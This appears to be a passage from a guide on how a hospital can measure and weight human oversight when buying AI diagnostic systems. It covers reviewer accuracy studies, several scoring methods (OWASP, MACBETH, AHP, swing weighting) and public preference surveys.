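All of this concerns a model that works roughly as advertised, but buyers often want a reviewer in case it stops working. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested how well reviewers handle that situation. The researchers asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Its actual accuracy was 90% over the first ten recordings,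 then 60%, 50% and finally zero. As a further clue, the sound in the last block didn't match the picture on the screen.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half had to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, and could then revise it. Arrangement 1 in the hospital's oversight specification uses this second procedure, known as cognitive forcing.

In the first block, the physicians and the AI together were right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for the AI alone. Even if the physicians corrected none of the AI's errors, they must have spoiled at least 9% of its correct answers. The hospital example assumes 2%. If B's doctors spoiled 10%, they would be less accurate than B's model alone, even if they caught all of its errors.

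As the AI got worse, joint accuracy fell too, to 58% in the last block. The AI was always wrong by then, so the physicians were correcting more than half of its errors. But they did worse than physicians working without the AI, whose accuracy stayed steady throughout. Few of them noticed the AI's decline. After the experiment, 12.5% mentioned it without prompting, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes in the system.

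Cognitive forcing didn't help. In the last block, physicians who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's did worse (52%) than those who saw the AI's answer first (65%). Many had evidently abandoned their own correct answers. Their self-confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt what they heard.

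This was a small study of one narrow task, and no hospital's software is likely to go from 90% to zero in 40 cases. The study isn't a reason for the hospital to drop Arrangement 1. Having the doctor read first may still preserve skills, and it lets the hospital see what the doctor thought before seeing the software's answer. But the hospital should no longer assume that reading first protects accuracy.

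### When the model is far ahead of the reviewer

The 2024 review found that people improved results when they were better than the AI and worsened them when they were worse. In some areas of medicine, the gap between people and AI is now wide. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* in which an AI system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) explains the method, which turns 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step encounters. The physician or AI asks questions and orders tests, and a separate language model releases each finding only on request.

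On these very hard cases, the AI named the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

Taken at face value, the first pair of figures means that in at least 47 of every 100 hard cases the AI was right and the physician would have been wrong. A physician who overrode the AI whenever their own diagnosis differed would therefore make the results much worse. According to the formula, a reviewer could still help. The AI gets 17% of cases wrong, so a physician who corrected half of those errors could spoil up to 10% of the correct diagnoses without lowering overall accuracy. But that physician would have to spot bad diagnoses without relying on their own, for example by checking whether the test results support the AI's conclusion.

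The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors. The Korean news report *"Better than a Doctor"* (Park, 2026) relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams, not to generalists. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. Diagnosing a patient over many steps also differs from reading one X-ray, so the comparison doesn't show that the hospital's radiologists are worse than system A, though it does make it risky to assume that they are better.

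### Running the test

The hospital can find out with its own trial, which needs to measure the doctors alone, the model alone and the two together on the same images. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that for oversight to count as successful, the pair should outperform the AI alone, or at least do no worse than unaided physicians. The first standard matters if the hospital could otherwise run the model by itself. The hospital's doctors read images unaided today, so a system that failed the second standard would leave them performing worse than they do now.

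Comparing the two systems reliably takes a large sample. In the table, B is 0.32 percentage points less accurate than A, or about three cases in 1,000. In a test on 1,000 images, chance alone could easily move either system's accuracy by more than a point. The catch rate is even harder to estimate, because B's model makes only 90 errors in 1,000 images. If the doctors catch 45 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and B beats A in only part of that range.

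One remedy is to fill the test with images the model is known to get wrong. With 400 errors, the margin shrinks to about five points either way. The hospital can then use the formula to combine the measured *c* and *f* with the model's real error rate. But doctors who see errors often may become more suspicious than they would be at work, which would raise *c* and probably *f* too. Several doctors should take part, because radiologists differ so much in how AI affects them.

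The hospital also has to decide what counts as a correct diagnosis. A later scan may confirm a fracture, but many chest conditions have no definitive test, which is why Agarwal and colleagues used a panel of specialists. The people who set the standard should not have seen the model's output, or the model will score well partly because it influenced their judgments.

### What joint accuracy leaves out

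A doctor who knows about a test and has an hour set aside for it is probably fresher than one at the end of a shift. According to the supplement to Berger and colleagues' paper, all 370 comparisons in the 2024 review came from laboratory or online settings, and none gave participants a second task. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder in practice. But working reviewers have months to learn how a system behaves, rather than the afternoon that test participants get. To see which effect is stronger, the hospital could run its trial during ordinary shifts and repeat it after six months.

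A single test also can't show how the system will cope with drift, a gradual change in the images or patients that makes the model less accurate. The formula favours review when drift occurs. Suppose a new scanner pushes both A's model and B's down to 70%. A would then be right 70% of the time, and B about 84% if its doctors still caught half the errors. The heart-sound trial partly supports this, since the physicians partly offset the AI's decline. It also suggests that they wouldn't raise the alarm, so the hospital could run for months at 84% without knowing. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed to spot such a decline, using tools that track shifts across many patients. The hospital can monitor A this way as easily as B.

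Joint accuracy also does not measure whether anyone is answerable for a decision or whether a patient can reach someone who will listen, so the hospital still needs its separate oversight criterion.

### Rare and severe errors

Defenders of review can reasonably answer much of this by arguing that average accuracy is the wrong test. The doctor is there to catch the one output in thousands that would kill someone, not to raise accuracy by half a percentage point. An error that occurs once in 10,000 cases changes accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, and a test on 1,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing no such case.

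The formula above treats all errors as equally bad, so it can't answer this reply. The remedy is to count each type of error separately and multiply it by its cost. For the hospital, the main types are missed fractures and false alarms. Review then reduces the total harm if

(cost of a miss × net misses removed) + (cost of a false alarm × net false alarms removed) > 0

where "net" means errors removed minus errors added, and can be negative.

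Suppose A's 60 errors per 1,000 cases are 20 missed fractures and 40 false alarms. A cautious doctor reviews every case, finds ten of the missed fractures, clears four of the false alarms and sends 19 healthy patients for a second scan. Errors rise from 60 to 65, so joint accuracy falls from 94% to 93.5%. But there are ten fewer missed fractures and 15 more false alarms. If a miss is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, the review was worth having, at least before counting the doctor's time.

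Such a doctor isn't being careless. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a radiologist should recommend follow-up whenever the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the radiologist should follow up any patient with more than about a 9% chance of disease. Most patients near that threshold will be healthy, and a plain accuracy test will count the doctor's decisions about them as wrongful overrides.

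The same method can justify review of a very accurate model. The 99% model makes ten errors in 1,000 cases. If one of them is severe, a reviewer with the usual figures (half of errors caught, 2% of correct outputs made wrong) removes an average of 4.5 ordinary errors and half a severe one, and adds about 20 ordinary ones. Accuracy drops to 97.5%, but review still does more good than harm if a severe error is at least 31 times as bad as an ordinary one. That is easy to believe if the severe error causes a death and the ordinary one a repeat scan.

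That calculation assumes that the reviewer catches severe errors as often as ordinary ones and never causes any, and neither assumption is safe. A severe error might be glaring or look completely normal, and reviewers find it hardest to stay alert when a system has worked flawlessly for months. If the hospital wants B to guard against rare disasters, the artificial errors it plants in the doctors' workload should include severe ones, with a safeguard to keep them out of patients' records.

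## Turning human oversight into a score

Joint accuracy leaves out some benefits of oversight, such as having someone answerable for a finding. To combine these benefits with accuracy and cost in a single total, the hospital has to score them. It can rate the designs on a short scale, award points for features, or count the decisions that meet a standard.

### A scale with three levels

The quickest way to score oversight is to give 0 for no review, 0.5 for review of flagged cases and 1 for review of every case. System A then scores 0, C scores 0.5 and B scores 1. Anyone can do this in a minute from the vendors' brochures, and two people using the same brochures will probably give the same scores.

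OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, uses the same three numbers in its 2026 scoring system for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Higher numbers mean more risk there, so the scale runs the other way. An agent scores 0 for autonomy if a human is always in the loop, 0.5 if it acts alone only in non-critical work, and 1 if it acts alone in critical systems. Nine other factors, such as how much the agent remembers and how easily people can trace its reasoning, use the same three numbers. The assessor adds up all ten and uses the sum to raise the severity rating of a known software flaw, which runs from 0 to 10:

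final score = [flaw + (10 − flaw) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier] × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier depends on whether a working attack exists and is normally 0.97. The mitigation factor is 1 unless the assessor can show that safeguards work.

In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker sends a customer-service agent a message that crashes the agents behind it. The flaw alone rates 7.1 and the factors add up to 8, which gives a final score of 9.4. If a person had to approve every action, autonomy would fall from 1 to 0, the sum would fall to 7, and the final score would be 9.1. Both scores are in the "critical" band, and OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent. Requiring human approval would therefore make no practical difference to this rating, because autonomy is only one of ten equally weighted factors. A buyer can't infer from this how many attacks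 a human approver would stop.

OWASP warns users not to average its final scores because they are not interval data. The ten numbers that OWASP adds together are not interval data either, so adding them has the same problem.

### What happens when the middle number changes

The hospital faces this problem as soon as it calculates a total. Suppose it scores each criterion from 0 for the worst offer to 1 for the best, multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. The weights, taken as given here, are 0.30 for accuracy, 0.25 for cost and 0.45 for oversight. A has the highest joint accuracy and scores 1, while B and C tie at 93.68% and score 0. On cost, A scores 1 at €4, B scores 0 at €12, and C scores (12 − 6) ÷ (12 − 4) = 0.75 at €6.

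| System | Accuracy (0.30) | Cost (0.25) | Oversight (0.45) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 |
| C, with flagged review at 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| C, with flagged review at 0.9 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.59 |

With flagged review scored at 0.5, A wins and C comes last. Then someone on the hospital's panel argues that reviewing the uncertain fifth of cases delivers most of what the hospital wants, and changes the 0.5 to 0.9. C moves from last place to first, even though the products haven't changed and the levels are still in the same order, with no review at the bottom and full review at the top.

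Both sets of numbers fit the ordinal scale equally well, but addition also uses the distances between the levels, and whoever assigned the numbers chose those distances. C overtakes B if flagged review is worth more than 0.58, and overtakes A if it is worth more than 0.81. Even a value of 0.5, which may feel neutral, assumes that the two steps between levels are equal.

The order of the levels is enough to compare A and B. They sit at opposite ends of the scale, so A beats B by 0.10 whatever value the middle level gets. A buyer can try every value that keeps the order, and if the same system always wins, the buyer doesn't need a better scale. Here C's total can be anything from 0.19 to 0.64, and A's 0.55 lies inside that range, so the hospital needs to know more about the middle level's value to choose between them.

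### Asking how big the steps are

It needs to know the relative size of the two steps, and value-difference methods collect that information. The best known is MACBETH, short for "Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique". Bana e Costa and Vansnick introduced it because standard ways of measuring value usually ask people "very difficult questions". An example here would be "What is flagged review worth between 0 and 1?" *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2004) describes the method as asking only for judgements in words about differences in value.

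The hospital's panel would compare the levels two at a time and rate how much better one is than the other, from "very weak" to "extreme". Suppose it rates the difference between none and flagged "strong", between flagged and full "weak", and between none and full "very strong". Software then uses linear programming, a technique for finding numbers that satisfy a set of inequalities, to look for scores that fit these ratings. Every "strong" difference must be larger than every "weak" one.

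Sometimes no such scores exist. If the panel had called each step "strong" but the whole distance "moderate", the whole would be smaller than either step. The software would report the contradiction, and the panel would have to revise an answer. Finding a contradiction is useful because Bana e Costa and Vansnick meant the results to inform a discussion.

Rating the first step "strong" and the second "weak" means the first step is larger, which puts flagged review above 0.5. That isn't enough to decide the hospital's purchase, because C can still finish first, second or last. The panel also has to look at a proposed number and say whether the distances seem right.

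In another method, the panel places cards between two levels to show how large the step is, with more cards for a larger step. *A new scaling MCDA procedure putting together* (2019) extends the method to levels that aren't next to each other, so the panel could also judge the distance from none to full directly and check it against the two steps. If the panel makes the first step four units and the second step one unit, flagged review is worth 4/5, or 0.8, and C's total is 0.5475, just below A's 0.55. One more card would make the first step five units, raising flagged review to 0.83 and C's total to 0.56, so the hospital would buy C instead of A.

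That is difficult to judge for something as vague as "oversight". The panel has to know what each level would provide and leave out the errors that doctors catch, to avoid counting them twice. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, from three with three levels to ten with five.

Panel members may also disagree for good reasons. A patients' representative who wants a doctor to look at every patient's image would see flagged review as a small step, since no doctor would see the images of four patients in five. A clinical director who mainly wants doctors to keep reading difficult images might think it provides nearly all the benefit. Averaging their answers would hide a disagreement about what oversight is for, and the hospital would do better to settle that first.

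The panel may not need a precise value for flagged review. C beats A only if flagged review is worth more than 0.81, which means that the first step must be worth more than about four times the second. Deciding whether to believe this claim is much easier than deciding exactly what flagged review is worth, and a panel that clearly rejects the claim can leave C behind A without agreeing on anything else. The hospital would have to recalculate the threshold if it changed its weights.

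### Points for answers to many questions

A points rubric replaces one large judgement with many small ones. Irons and colleagues at CSIRO, the Australian science agency, built one to help organisations choose among automation, augmentation and collaboration. In automation, the AI does the whole task. In augmentation, it advises a person who decides. In collaboration, the person and the AI go back and forth until they reach a decision.

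The rubric has 18 criteria covering the task itself, the effect on workers and the reasons for wanting AI. An answer earns 0 points if it favours automation, 2 if it favours keeping a human in the loop and 4 if it favours collaboration. The assessor multiplies each answer's points by a weight from 1 to 3 and adds up the results. One criterion is whether the task is high-stakes, "with serious consequences if something goes wrong". A yes favours keeping a human in the loop and the criterion has a weight of 3, so it adds 2 × 3 = 6 points.

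Irons and colleagues tried the rubric on nine tasks from three kinds of scientific work: growing protein crystals, annotating genomes and digitising biological collections. They drew the answers from interviews with experts who do the work.

| Task | High stakes? | Total | Suggested mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph specimens | Yes | 16 | Automation |
| Judge whether a crystal has formed | No | 24 | Augmentation |
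| Transcribe specimen labels | Yes | 25 | Augmentation |
| Check the transcribed data | Yes | 29 | Augmentation |
| Choose the first conditions for growing crystals | No | 30 | Augmentation |
| Check the annotated genome data | No | 30 | Augmentation |
| Choose follow-up conditions for growing crystals | No | 35 | Collaboration |
| Identify genes | No | 35 | Collaboration |
| Identify what genes do | No | 35 | Collaboration |

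The only task that scored as a candidate for automation is one the researchers had marked as high-stakes. That mark raised its score towards human involvement, but the task is routine, involves no decision and carries little uncertainty, so it earned few points elsewhere. The three high-stakes tasks average about 23 points and the other six average 31.5, even though the high-stakes question has the largest weight in the rubric and a yes raises the score. All three high-stakes tasks come from the biological collections, so their lower scores may have more to do with that work than with the rubric.

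Automating the photography may well be sensible, but someone who sees only the total, 16, cannot tell that the researchers expected serious consequences if something went wrong. Low scores on routine matters can offset a high score that signals a serious risk. Irons and colleagues recognise this, and write that a social or ethical reason for keeping a human in the loop might rule out full automation whatever the other answers are. They also accept that scoring automation at 0, augmentation at 2 and collaboration at 4 wrongly implies a linear relationship between the three. They wanted a rough figure, and thought the list of questions might be more useful than the total.

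Their raters also disagreed often. Two researchers reviewed each task, and on about a fifth of the scores (roughly 32 of 162) they gave opposite answers, such as yes and no or low and high. On another 15%, one researcher chose "medium" and the other chose "low" or "high". They resolved the opposite answers through discussion and averaged the milder differences. The researchers had already scored a practice task together and adjusted the wording of the questions, so raters new to the rubric might disagree more.

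Disagreement on that scale can change a recommendation. A different answer to the high-stakes question moves a total by six points, while only five points separate the highest augmentation score from the collaboration tasks. Two raters can settle on one answer through discussion, but another pair might have settled on the opposite one. A hospital that uses a rubric should therefore have several people fill it in separately and look at the range of totals before they try to agree.

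A more basic limitation is that this rubric can't help the hospital choose between offers. It scores the task, and A, B and C all do the same task, so all three would get the same total. The hospital could still use it before inviting offers, to decide what sort of human role to ask for.

To do that, it would need a rubric for the oversight arrangement. It could give 0, 1 or 2 points to each of the seven items in its oversight specification, such as time per case, training and the power to change the outcome. Arrangement 1, in which a doctor has four minutes per case and can correct any finding, would score the full 14. If a vendor offered the same arrangement but removed the doctor's power to change anything, it would still score 12 out of 14, or 0.86, even though the doctor, however well trained and unhurried, could not stop a wrong finding from going out.

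Sterz and colleagues treat the power to change the outcome as essential to oversight, so a high score for training shouldn't make up for its absence. Multiplying the scores for the essential items would prevent that, because a zero on any of them makes the product zero.

### Counting the decisions that meet a standard

Scales and rubrics both describe an arrangement on paper. A third approach looks at the decisions the system actually makes. Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, proposed a family of scores based on whether a system's decisions meet an ethical standard. The ratio version is

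score = (1/*N*) × Σ *Dᵢaᵢ*

*N* is the number of decisions. For each decision *i*, *aᵢ* is 1 if the decision meets the standard and 0 if it doesn't. *Dᵢ* is the size of the decision, which is normally 1, so the score is the share of decisions that meet the standard. Other versions score a single decision, add up a total, or average values between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no answers.

The standard can concern the content of a decision, such as whether it does more good than harm, or it can be procedural and concern how somebody reached the decision. Transparency is a procedural standard, and so is most of what the hospital wants from its oversight score.

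Waters and colleagues claim that their scores can be used to compare humans, machines and combinations of the two, because all of them make decisions. In their example of bail and parole, they give human decision-makers 0.5 for transparency, democracy and legal responsibility, humans who use risk-assessment software 0.2, and the software itself 0.1. They argue that people can appeal against a human decision and look up public records, but have no official way to challenge the software's risk scores, and that most of the software is closed to inspection.

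Those numbers put the mixed system much closer to the machine than to the human, whereas a three-level scale would have put it in the middle. But Waters and colleagues write that precise figures are hard to justify without more research, and that their scores rest partly on their own interpretation of the evidence. The example shows that the three kinds of system fit in one table, but not whether independent evaluators would give them the same scores.

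The hospital can improve on an estimate by counting the decisions that meet its standard. Suppose the standard is that a reviewer examined the decision with enough time and authority to change it. Out of 1,000 findings, A scores 0 and C scores 200/1,000, or 0.2. B scores 1 if its doctors work as Arrangement 1 describes, but 0.7 if the records show that they rushed 300 of the cases. Under Arrangement 2, in which doctors have ten seconds and can't correct a finding, B would score close to 0, even though it would still get full marks on the three-level scale based on its brochure. With 0.2 for oversight, C's total falls to 0.28.

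Waters and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons are unlikely to mean much unless the evaluator counts decisions the same way for every system. C's vendor could claim a perfect score by counting only the 200 decisions that doctors make, all of which doctors examine. The hospital can prevent this by counting one final finding per image for all three systems. Waters and colleagues also accept that people will keep disagreeing about what ethical terms mean, that most measures of these terms are only partial proxies, and that forgetting this can itself cause ethical problems.

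The share of decisions reviewed doesn't measure how valuable the reviews are. A share of 0.4 means twice as many reviewed decisions as 0.2, but the first 200 reviews may be worth more to the hospital than the next 200. The hospital therefore still has to ask its panel how much each increase is worth.

If the hospital cares about a doctor being answerable for each patient's finding, every patient counts once, and the plain share is easier to defend than a score based on errors. C's flagged cases contain half of its model's errors, so counting errors would give C a score of 0.5, but it would also bring back the double counting.

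The hospital could also use *D* to give serious cases more weight, by assigning a possible tumour a 5 and a possible sprain a 1. It should then divide by the sum of the *D* values instead of by *N*, because otherwise the score can rise above 1.

### Scores that reward the appearance of oversight

A vendor or department that knows how the hospital calculates the score can raise it without improving anything. Waters and colleagues' simplest transparency score has this weakness. It gives a decision 1 if an explanation is available from LIME or SHAP, tools that estimate which features of an input mattered most to an output, and 0 if not. A vendor could reach 100% by attaching an explanation to every finding, even if the explanations were wrong. Waters and colleagues themselves note that LIME's explanations can be highly misleading about what happens inside a model. OWASP lists deliberate tampering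 with such explanations as an emerging form of attack, though few people have documented it so far.

Waters and colleagues also offer a stricter score, which multiplies three values: whether the system provides an explanation, whether people can understand it, and whether it is faithful to what the model did. They score accountability the same way, based on whether an identifiable person will answer for a mistake, whether anyone can enforce that, and whether the compensation would be adequate. A hospital that named a clinical director but gave patients no way to pursue a complaint would score zero for accountability.

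The share of decisions reviewed is just as easy to inflate. If a click counts as a review, doctors can click without checking the image. If a review must last two minutes, they can leave the image open while they do something else. They have more reason to do this if the score counts in their appraisal.

C's vendor could also set the software to flag more cases. Suppose it flags an extra 200 of the easiest images, which contain only five model errors. With the same catch and override rates, doctors would remove 2.5 errors and add 3.9. At €8 per review, the average cost of a case would rise by €1.60. C would be less accurate and more expensive, but its oversight score would double to 0.4 and its total would rise from 0.28 to 0.32.

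One defence is to score the rules and the results separately. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, grade each aspect of an AI system twice, once for the process its makers followed and once for the outcome. Each grade has four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One aspect, for example, is whether a system suits an organisation's way of working. Its process grade is "lagging" if the team never considered how people do the task today, and its outcome grade is "lagging" if the old way was better in every relevant respect. Applied to B, this would keep a good grade for a well-written review policy from hiding the fact that doctors have no time to follow it.

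Kim and colleagues want outsiders to do the grading, to avoid conflicts of interest. They have tried their method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-allocation tool at a public agency, and they describe the evidence for its effectiveness as exploratory. It's worth copying straight away their rule that a system gets the lowest overall grade if its evaluators didn't get enough access to judge it, so a vendor that refuses to share its review records can't get a respectable score.

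The hospital can check the records using the artificial errors it plants in its doctors' workload. If doctors miss most of the planted errors in cases the records list as properly examined, the hospital has reason to doubt the records.

The hospital can also require the vendor to prove that human oversight works. OWASP assumes that safeguards are weak or absent unless the assessor can demonstrate that they work under real conditions. In the customer-service example, the score would fall from 9.4 to 6.3 only if the safeguards passed this test. A hospital that followed the same rule would start B's oversight score at 0, the same as A's, and raise it only as the vendor produced records of cases in which a doctor had the time and authority to change the finding.

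## Deciding how much weight human oversight gets

When the hospital first combined its scores, it gave accuracy a weight of 0.30, cost 0.25 and oversight 0.45, and A came first. Nobody has justified those weights yet, and the result depends on them. A scores best on accuracy and cost, and B scores best on oversight, so B overtakes A once oversight gets more than half of the weight.

Asking the hospital's panel how important oversight is compared with accuracy won't produce a usable weight.

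### What a weight measures

The hospital scores the worst offer on each criterion 0 and the best 1, so a criterion's weight is the value of going from the worst offer to the best on that criterion. Decision analysts call this change the swing. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), which is UK government guidance, explains this with the example of choosing a family car. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it does little to separate them, even though most buyers would call it highly important.

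Accuracy at the hospital is a similar case. The joint accuracies are 94% for A and 93.68% for B and C, a swing of 32 errors in 10,000 cases. Before the hospital tested the systems with its doctors, it had only the models' own accuracies, which ranged from 91% to 94%, a swing of 300 errors. If the panel had chosen a weight of 0.30 based on those 300 errors and kept it after the test, each error would now count more than nine times as much as the panel intended.

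People make this mistake easily. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments on three ways of asking for weights. When people rated importance directly, their weights should have changed with the size of the range but didn't. Parnell and Trainor (2009), writing for systems engineers, observe that many analysts who don't know the theory set weights by importance alone.

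### Swing weighting, step by step

In swing weighting, the panel weighs the change from the worst to the best level of each criterion, so it first describes both levels. For oversight, the worst level is that no doctor sees any finding, and the best is that a doctor examines every finding with enough time and authority to change it. The errors that doctors catch don't belong in this description because joint accuracy already includes them.

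The panel then imagines an offer that is worst on every criterion, with 93.68% accuracy, a cost of €12 a case and no human review. The panel may improve one criterion to its best level. If it picks oversight, that improvement gets 100 points, and the panel rates the other two improvements against it. If it thinks avoiding 32 errors is worth about two thirds as much, accuracy gets 67 points. If it thinks saving €8 a case is worth a little over half as much, cost gets 56. Dividing each score by the total of 223 gives weights of 0.30 for accuracy, 0.25 for cost and 0.45 for oversight.

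*An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the UK Government Analysis Function, suggests having people rank the swings before rating them. People asked twice tend to give the same ranking, but their ratings vary more.

According to the guide, facilitators also shouldn't ignore anyone who answers "it depends". A panel member might say that the value of full review depends on how accurate the model is. That suggests the criteria aren't independent, in which case adding up weighted scores isn't valid. The member may still be thinking of doctors as people who catch errors, which the panel can correct by repeating what the criterion covers. But someone could reasonably care more about having an answerable doctor when the software is wrong more often. In that case the panel should try to redefine the criteria.

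More controversially, the guide advises keeping cost out of the weights. The hospital's panel would then weight only accuracy and oversight, at 0.40 and 0.60 if it kept the same proportions. B would score 0.60 and A 0.40, and the hospital would ask whether B's advantage was worth another €8 a case. This is the same judgement as before, but it is harder to overlook when the price is shown next to the benefit.

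### Comparing criteria in pairs

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, derives weights by having the panel compare two criteria at a time. The panel scores each pair from 1 to 9, where 1 means equally important, 3 means one is moderately more important and 9 means one is extremely more important. Even numbers are for judgments in between.

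Suppose the panel gives oversight a 2 against accuracy, accuracy a 2 against cost, and oversight a 3 against cost. The answers go into a table, with the reverse comparisons as fractions:

| | Oversight | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

With three criteria, the weights come from multiplying the numbers in each row, taking the cube root, and dividing each result by the total. The cube roots are 1.82 for oversight, 1 for accuracy and 0.55 for cost, which give weights of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16. Oversight now has more than half of the weight, so B wins.

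The three answers don't quite fit together. If oversight is twice as important as accuracy and accuracy twice as important as cost, oversight should be four times as important as cost, but the panel said three. AHP measures such mismatches with

consistency index = (*λ* − *n*) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of criteria, and *λ* is the table's largest eigenvalue, which equals *n* if the answers are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. The software divides this index by the average index for tables filled in at random, which is 0.58 for three criteria. By convention, the panel should reconsider its answers if the result is above 10%. The hospital's table has a *λ* of 3.009 and a result of 0.8%, well below that limit.

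Suppose instead that the panel had rated cost twice as important as oversight and kept its other answers. It would then prefer oversight to accuracy, accuracy to cost, and cost to oversight. The calculated weights would be a third each, which would reflect nobody's opinion. The check is useful for catching circular preferences like these, and in this case its result would be 43%.

The consistency check can also flag a sensible panel. If oversight is five times as important as accuracy, and accuracy five times as important as cost, then oversight should be 25 times as important as cost, but the scale stops at 9. A panel that answers 9 gets a result just over 10%. The smallest preference the panel can express in whole numbers is two to one, so the scale doesn't include the ratios behind the original weights, such as 0.45 to 0.30.

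More seriously, the check tests only whether the answers agree with each other. A panel can pass it perfectly even if it compared the words "oversight" and "accuracy" without looking at the swings.

Heinrich, Janiesch and colleagues (2025), in *Decision factors for the selection of AI-based decision support systems*, used AHP to choose among three AI systems that predict when aircraft turbines will fail. They had 120 people compare performance, effort and transparency, which got weights of 0.61, 0.21 and 0.18. Everyone's answers were within the 10% limit on inconsistency. Human oversight wasn't among the criteria, so the study can't help the hospital set that weight, but it does show a problem with comparing criteria by name. The systems' typical prediction errors were about 13.5, 14.2 and 21.2 flights. If a buyer ruled out the third system for some other reason, the gap between the best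 and worst errors would shrink from about 7.7 flights to about 0.7. Accuracy should then get much less weight, but the participants' answers would give it the same weight as before, because they didn't take the size of that gap into account.

### Turning the weights into prices

Once cost is one of the criteria, its weight sets an exchange rate between points and money, which the hospital can use to see what the other weights imply. The cost swing over 10,000 cases is €80,000 and has a weight of 0.25, so each hundredth of the total score is worth €3,200.

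| Criterion | Weight | Swing per 10,000 cases | Value of the swing | Implied price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 32 fewer errors | €96,000 | €3,000 per avoided error |
| Cost | 0.25 | €80,000 saved | €80,000 | |
| Oversight | 0.45 | From no review to full review | €144,000 | €14.40 per case |

*Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another. Most people would struggle to say whether a weight of 0.45 is too high, but they can have an opinion about a trade-off of €14.40.

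The panel may well reject the value that these weights give to human review. It is more than B's whole price of €12 a case, even though the accuracy score already covers the errors that doctors catch. It also makes full review worth 48 errors in every 10,000 cases (€144,000 ÷ €3,000). A panel member who wouldn't accept 48 more wrong findings in return for answerability, practice for doctors and the other remaining benefits should ask for a lower weight.

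If the panel decides that these benefits are worth at most €5 a case, they don't justify B's extra €8, and A is the better choice whatever an avoided error is worth.

Objecting to the other price has the opposite effect. Suppose the finance director accepts €14.40 for review but proposes €1,000 per error instead of €3,000, because most errors lead only to a repeat scan. B's 32 extra errors then count for €32,000 and its extra cost is €80,000, but its review is worth €144,000, so B comes out €32,000 ahead of A. Converting these prices back gives weights of 0.13 for accuracy, 0.31 for cost and 0.56 for oversight. As long as review is worth €14.40, B beats A whenever avoiding an error is worth less than €2,000. The hospital may be able to estimate the value of an avoided error from its own records of repeat scans, delayed treatment and compensation.

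The pairwise answers look stranger when the hospital converts them into euros. The panel called oversight only moderately more important than cost, but under the resulting weights, full review is worth about €26 a case and an avoided error about €4,500.

These prices apply only if, within the range, each euro matters as much as any other euro and each error as much as any other error. That's a reasonable assumption for 32 errors, but it might not be for a bill that would force the hospital to close a clinic.

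### Asking the public

A hospital panel is small, and its members aren't necessarily patients. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarizes recent research as showing that the public generally welcomes medical AI as a support tool, as long as a physician supervises the final decision. But a hospital can't tell from this how much accuracy or money people would give up for that supervision.

In *Population preferences for AI system features across eight different decision-making contexts*, Holm and Ploug (2023) surveyed 643 Danish adults about AI in decisions ranging from medical diagnosis to parking tickets. Respondents rated how far they agreed that each of five features was important: a responsible human, an explanation, no discrimination, good performance, and knowing that AI was involved. On a scale from 1 (complete agreement) to 5 (complete disagreement), the average was below 2 for every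 feature in every context. Holm and Ploug acknowledge that their survey can't show how people would trade one feature for another.

It does suggest that the value of a human role varies with the decision. Of the five features, having a human responsible came first for medical diagnosis (1.36) and last for parking tickets (1.90). The differences are small, but they're a reason not to apply a weight from one kind of decision to another.

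Choice-based surveys, also called conjoint surveys or discrete choice experiments, make people trade features off against each other without asking them to state weights. Each respondent sees two or more invented options that differ in several features and picks one. The researchers vary the features independently over thousands of choices, then estimate how much each feature changes the chance that people pick an option.

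Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 1,027 Danish adults. Each respondent made 12 choices among three uses of AI in a hospital, with the option of rejecting all three. The uses differed in six features, including whether the physician or the system was responsible for the decision. A statistical model scored each level of each feature. The score was 3.8 higher when the physician rather than the system was responsible, and about 0.59 higher when the AI was significantly better than a physician rather than equally good.

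A feature's share of the total weight is roughly its swing divided by the sum of all six swings. Ploug and colleagues report shares of 46.8% for physician responsibility, 27.3% for explanation, 14.8% for discrimination testing and 6.6% for performance.

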